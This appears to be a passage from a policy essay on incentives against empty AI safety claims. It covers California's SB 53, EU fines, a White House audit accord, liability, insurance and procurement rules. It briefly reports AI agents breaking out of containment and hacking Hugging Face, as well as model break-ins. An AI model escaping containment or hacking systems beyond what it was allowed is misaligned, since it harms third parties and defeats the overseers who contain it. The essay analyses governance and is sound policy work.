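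An earlier version of the bill set a maximum penalty of $10 million, which would still have left B's maker with $43 million. Lawmakers cut it to meet opponents' concerns, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and exempted statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Anthropic supported the bill, which makes sense for a company that sells on safety, since penalties for false claims hurt its imitators more than they hurt a company whose claims are true.

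The good-faith exemption protects honest mistakes, probably including Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins, which it later corrected. The exemption may also discourage companies from checking their claims thoroughly, because a false claim is easier to defend if nobody at the company has found evidence against it.

The duty to follow a published framework has a similar side effect, because a company that promises a lot has more commitments it can be penalized for breaking than one that promises little. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

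Buyers may never learn about the incidents that would expose an empty safety claim. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymous. Most near misses don't have to be reported, because nearly every category of incident requires actual harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

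Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules. They also think California needs fuller reports of serious incidents and better ways to evaluate companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offenses that include giving the regulator misleading information. This power took effect in August 2026.

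The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act. Signatories of the safety and security chapter agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They only have to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator can check far more than the bank can.

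The maximum EU fine for a developer with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, more than the $225 million needed to deter B's empty claim. But a safety brand is usually worth more to a bigger company. If a company making an empty claim has a 20% chance of getting caught, a fine of 3% of turnover costs it 0.6% of turnover on average, so the fine deters only empty claims that bring in less than that. For Anthropic, 0.6% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $200 million.

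### Outside audits

An audit can make an empty safety claim harder to sustain by requiring the seller to pass a real test. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. The companies later agreed to deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

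| Layer | What it does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses the controls independently | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
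| Independent board committee | Receives the reports and oversees the response | Companies aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Companies that choose their own auditors can look for a lenient one. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and each auditor has an independent 20% chance of passing B's weak safeguards. Each additional audit brings in $10 million on average (20% of the $50 million premium), so B's maker should keep hiring auditors until one passes B, and publish only that report. If the company had to publish every result, hiring another auditor would lose money on average once a failed audit reduced sales by more than about $6 million.

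The accord allows this because it doesn't define who may audit or what independence means. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. An auditor might check controls it helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work. Stricter qualifications would also protect established firms like Schellman from cheaper competitors, but TRUSTe's seal showed that certification can fail badly without them.

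One remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body approves the testers. Singapore has turned to it for AI testers. Accreditation can screen out incompetent testers, but even competent ones can't reliably detect hidden intentions if no reliable test exists, and they still depend on the developer for their next contract.

California may go further than the accord. Lawmakers once planned to require audits under SB 53 starting in 2030, to give what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (December 2026) reported a new proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models. These auditors would be harder to mislead than outside auditors who see only a finished report.

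Safety audits also leave companies free to hurry. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. Another California bill, SB 27, would address speed directly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that it would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in developing their successors. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects very good objections to its main provisions. SB 27 is the closest of the measures discussed here to the common rule in the race model, although a state law might not bind every competitor.

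### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, including harm from missing safeguards, whatever it has claimed about them. But losses beyond a company's assets don't deter it further, because it goes bankrupt either way. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $50 million a year to the world and costs $10 million. The table shows how much the developer would save in expected damages by installing it.

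| Developer's worth | Most it could pay | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $50,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $100 billion | $50 million |

Only the largest developer has enough reason to buy. Even it would spend too little to prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe, since it could pay only 15% of the damage. If the catastrophe would destroy the company anyway, liability adds no further incentive, because its owners already stand to lose everything.

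Liability also requires a victim to show which company caused the harm. This is simple when an agent deletes a customer's records, but much harder when an attacker used several models, including an open model he modified himself.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the judgment-proof problem. Courts would award extra damages when a model did limited harm but could have done far more. If a break-in by a model caused $1 million in damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion, the developer would pay an extra $10 million while it still had the money. But courts would have to estimate that chance, and experts could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred.

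### Insurance

An insurer has a stronger reason than an auditor to check whether a company's safety claims are true, because it stands to lose its own money if they are false. It can charge less to companies with real safeguards, which makes those safeguards more profitable, and refuse the discount to companies that only claim to have them.

Insurance works well for ordinary accidents. Suppose a data leak costs $5 million, and product A leaks once in ten years on average while product B leaks once in five. Insuring A costs $500,000 a year less, so an insurer can afford to inspect both products carefully.

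Insurance works badly for catastrophes because every policy has a limit. If the limit is $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $10 trillion one. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of the larger disaster by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100 million a year to the world but saves the insurer only $10,000. Raising the limit isn't a simple solution. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

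Existing AI insurance mostly covers business losses. Munich Re, a reinsurer, has for example sold cover since 2018 for AI models that perform worse than promised. The quarterly tests behind AIUC's certificate could show that an insured agent has become less safe since its last inspection. According to Desai, AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA now offer the certificate together with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data. A bank that buys an insured agent is better protected against the agent's mistakes, but the policy gives nobody much reason to prevent a pandemic.

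Insurance could cover larger AI losses if companies shared the cost of accidents, as US nuclear reactor owners do. Reactor owners must buy about $500 million of private cover per site, and if an accident costs more, every owner contributes to a shared pool. The total is about $16 billion, a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion loss. But the pool gives each owner a financial reason to care whether its competitors are careful. A similar pool could give AI companies that incentive, which they otherwise lack.

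Amodei has suggested a gentler version of this mutual supervision, an industry safety association like those airlines have. Airlines have good reason to share lessons from near misses because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. AI companies only partly share that interest because a rival's scandal can also send them customers, as ChatGPT's did for Claude. Agreements among competitors can also break competition law. Gan notes that even the White House accord's plan for regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

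### Purchasing rules

A government that buys AI can refuse to deal with companies that lack certain safeguards. It has more reason than a bank to do so, because it acts for a whole population. If Americans would bear a quarter of a $10 trillion loss, the safeguard that cuts the chance of that loss by 1 in 100,000 is worth $25 million a year to them. That is five times the $5 million that the cheaper version cost in the earlier example.

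Governments can also judge some claims that a bank can't. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points to the US government's access to classified intelligence and its expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the blueprint includes a "procurement gate" and argues that the proposal "is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

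The figures for imitation support that criticism. If federal contracts added $300 million to the $50 million that B's maker already earns from its claim, the company would have a strong reason to spend $80 million on real safeguards. It would also have more reason to fake them, and the penalty needed to deter faking would rise from $225 million to over $1.7 billion. A purchasing rule without reliable audits could therefore increase safetywashing. A developer might also build a safer version for the government and keep selling the old one to everyone else.

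Governments don't always want safer products, either. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) summarizes revised US procurement guidelines, whose best-known aim was to keep ideological bias out of the models agencies buy. In the Pentagon dispute, the government used its buying power against a supplier that insisted on limits. Purchasing rules reward whatever the government wants, which can change after an election.

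### Costs for small companies and standards that become targets

Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A $20 million audit costs 4% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but about 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Desai warns that if small developers can't afford assurance, gaps will remain across the market. California answered this objection by applying most of SB 53 only to companies above the $500 million threshold, which it had raised from $100 million. A small company with a dangerous model is therefore exempt from most of the rules, even though the law acknowledges that smaller developers may pose a catastrophic risk in the future.

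Keeping small companies out doesn't clearly increase catastrophic risk. In Gan's model, two racing companies were less dangerous than three. But customers would probably pay higher prices, and a few protected companies might have more influence over the rules that bind them.

Companies may also stop improving their safeguards once they meet a minimum standard. Suppose product A's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, product B's block 90%, and a certificate requires 90%. Both qualify, and a bank that looks only for the certificate will pay the same premium for either. A's maker then earns nothing extra from its better safeguards and has a commercial reason to let them slip to 90%.

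Publishing the scores would preserve A's advantage if buyers read them and the test resembles what attackers do. Regulators can also raise the minimum as safeguards improve. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes each year to which models and companies the law covers, but it doesn't require the agency to recommend changes to how safe the models must be.
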